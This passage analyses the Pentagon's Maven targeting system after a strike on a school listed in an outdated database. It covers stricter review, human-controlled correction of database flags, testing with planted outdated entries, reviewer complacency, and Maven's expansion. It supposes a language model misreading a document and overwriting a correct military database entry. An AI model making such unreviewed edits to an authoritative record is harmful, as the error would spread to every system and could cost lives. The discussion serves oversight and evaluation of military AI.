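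The effect of stricter review depends on what it requires. The most direct remedy for the failure at Minab would be to require vetting of any target entry that nobody has checked recently, but it is unclear from the summary whether CENTCOM has done that. If the stricter process only adds another officer who reads the same entry, that officer will tend to repeat the earlier reviewers' mistakes.

### The uncorrected database

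Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and a commander removes it from one strike plan, the database may still list it as a naval facility. The next planner could select it again, perhaps in another system without such flags. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they were still worried that old intelligence could cause deadly errors.

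Letting Maven edit the database freely would be risky, because a language model that misread a document could replace a correct entry with a wrong one and pass the error to every system that uses the database. The military could instead send each flag to a named analyst, who must accept or reject the correction by a deadline, and suspend strikes on the site until the analyst decides. This would keep a person in charge of the record and would have provided a process for handling the 2019 note. But it requires enough analysts, and Shanahan's account suggests that the military was short of them long before the war.

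Pentagon officials offer the reassurance that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders make the final decisions. This rule was already in force on February 28. It also means that a correct flag can save lives only if a person acts on it.

### Whether the changes have worked

The Yeshiva World's summary of the changes gives no figures for how many targets the new checks have removed, how many flags were false or how many errors still got through. Counting later errors would not settle whether the checks work. If Cooper was right that only one strike in 13,000 went wrong, the military would need about 78,000 further strikes without an error to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen by half. If he was wrong, the original error rate is unknown, which leaves no baseline for comparison.

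CENTCOM could learn more by planting outdated entries among real ones in an exercise, then counting how many Maven flags and how many the reviewers stop with and without Maven's help. The planted cases would have to differ from Minab, because a system that Palantir improved after the strike will presumably recognise a school with a painted playground. The next wrong entry might be a former barracks that is now a clinic but looks unchanged.

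Such a test would also show whether people check less carefully now that Maven can warn them. Suppose reviewers used to catch five of ten outdated entries and Maven now flags eight. If reviewers still catch half of what Maven misses, one outdated entry remains. If they stop checking unflagged entries, two remain, which is still fewer than the five they used to miss. But if Maven flags only three and reviewers stop checking the rest, seven get through. This possibility should be taken seriously because some staff already expected warnings from Maven before it could give them.

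A change of model complicates any comparison, because the new model may miss different things from the old one and earlier results might not apply to it. After Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. CSIS noted that it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude in Maven.

The Pentagon kept expanding Maven after the strike. On March 9, nine days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a permanent programme with its own budget. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior Pentagon official said at a conference that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September 22. The official attributed the growth to the war and to people seeing the system's power.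 Another official at the conference called its effects "magic on the battlefield."

This growth does not show that the repairs restored anyone's trust. Palantir had claimed the number of users was already doubling every six months, so a doubling in about eight months is no faster than before. Neither the strike nor the changes obviously affected the trend, and many people may use Maven because their command has adopted it. Outside the Pentagon, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran.

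Hudson proposes borrowing a rule from software engineering called an error budget. When a service fails more often than an agreed limit, its engineers stop releasing new features until they understand the problem. Suspending Maven in the middle of a war could have put American troops at risk and pushed planners back to slower systems that used the same bad data. A narrower rule would have done much less harm. CENTCOM could have paused attacks on fixed sites whose entries nobody had verified in the past two years, and resumed them once staff had checked the entries.
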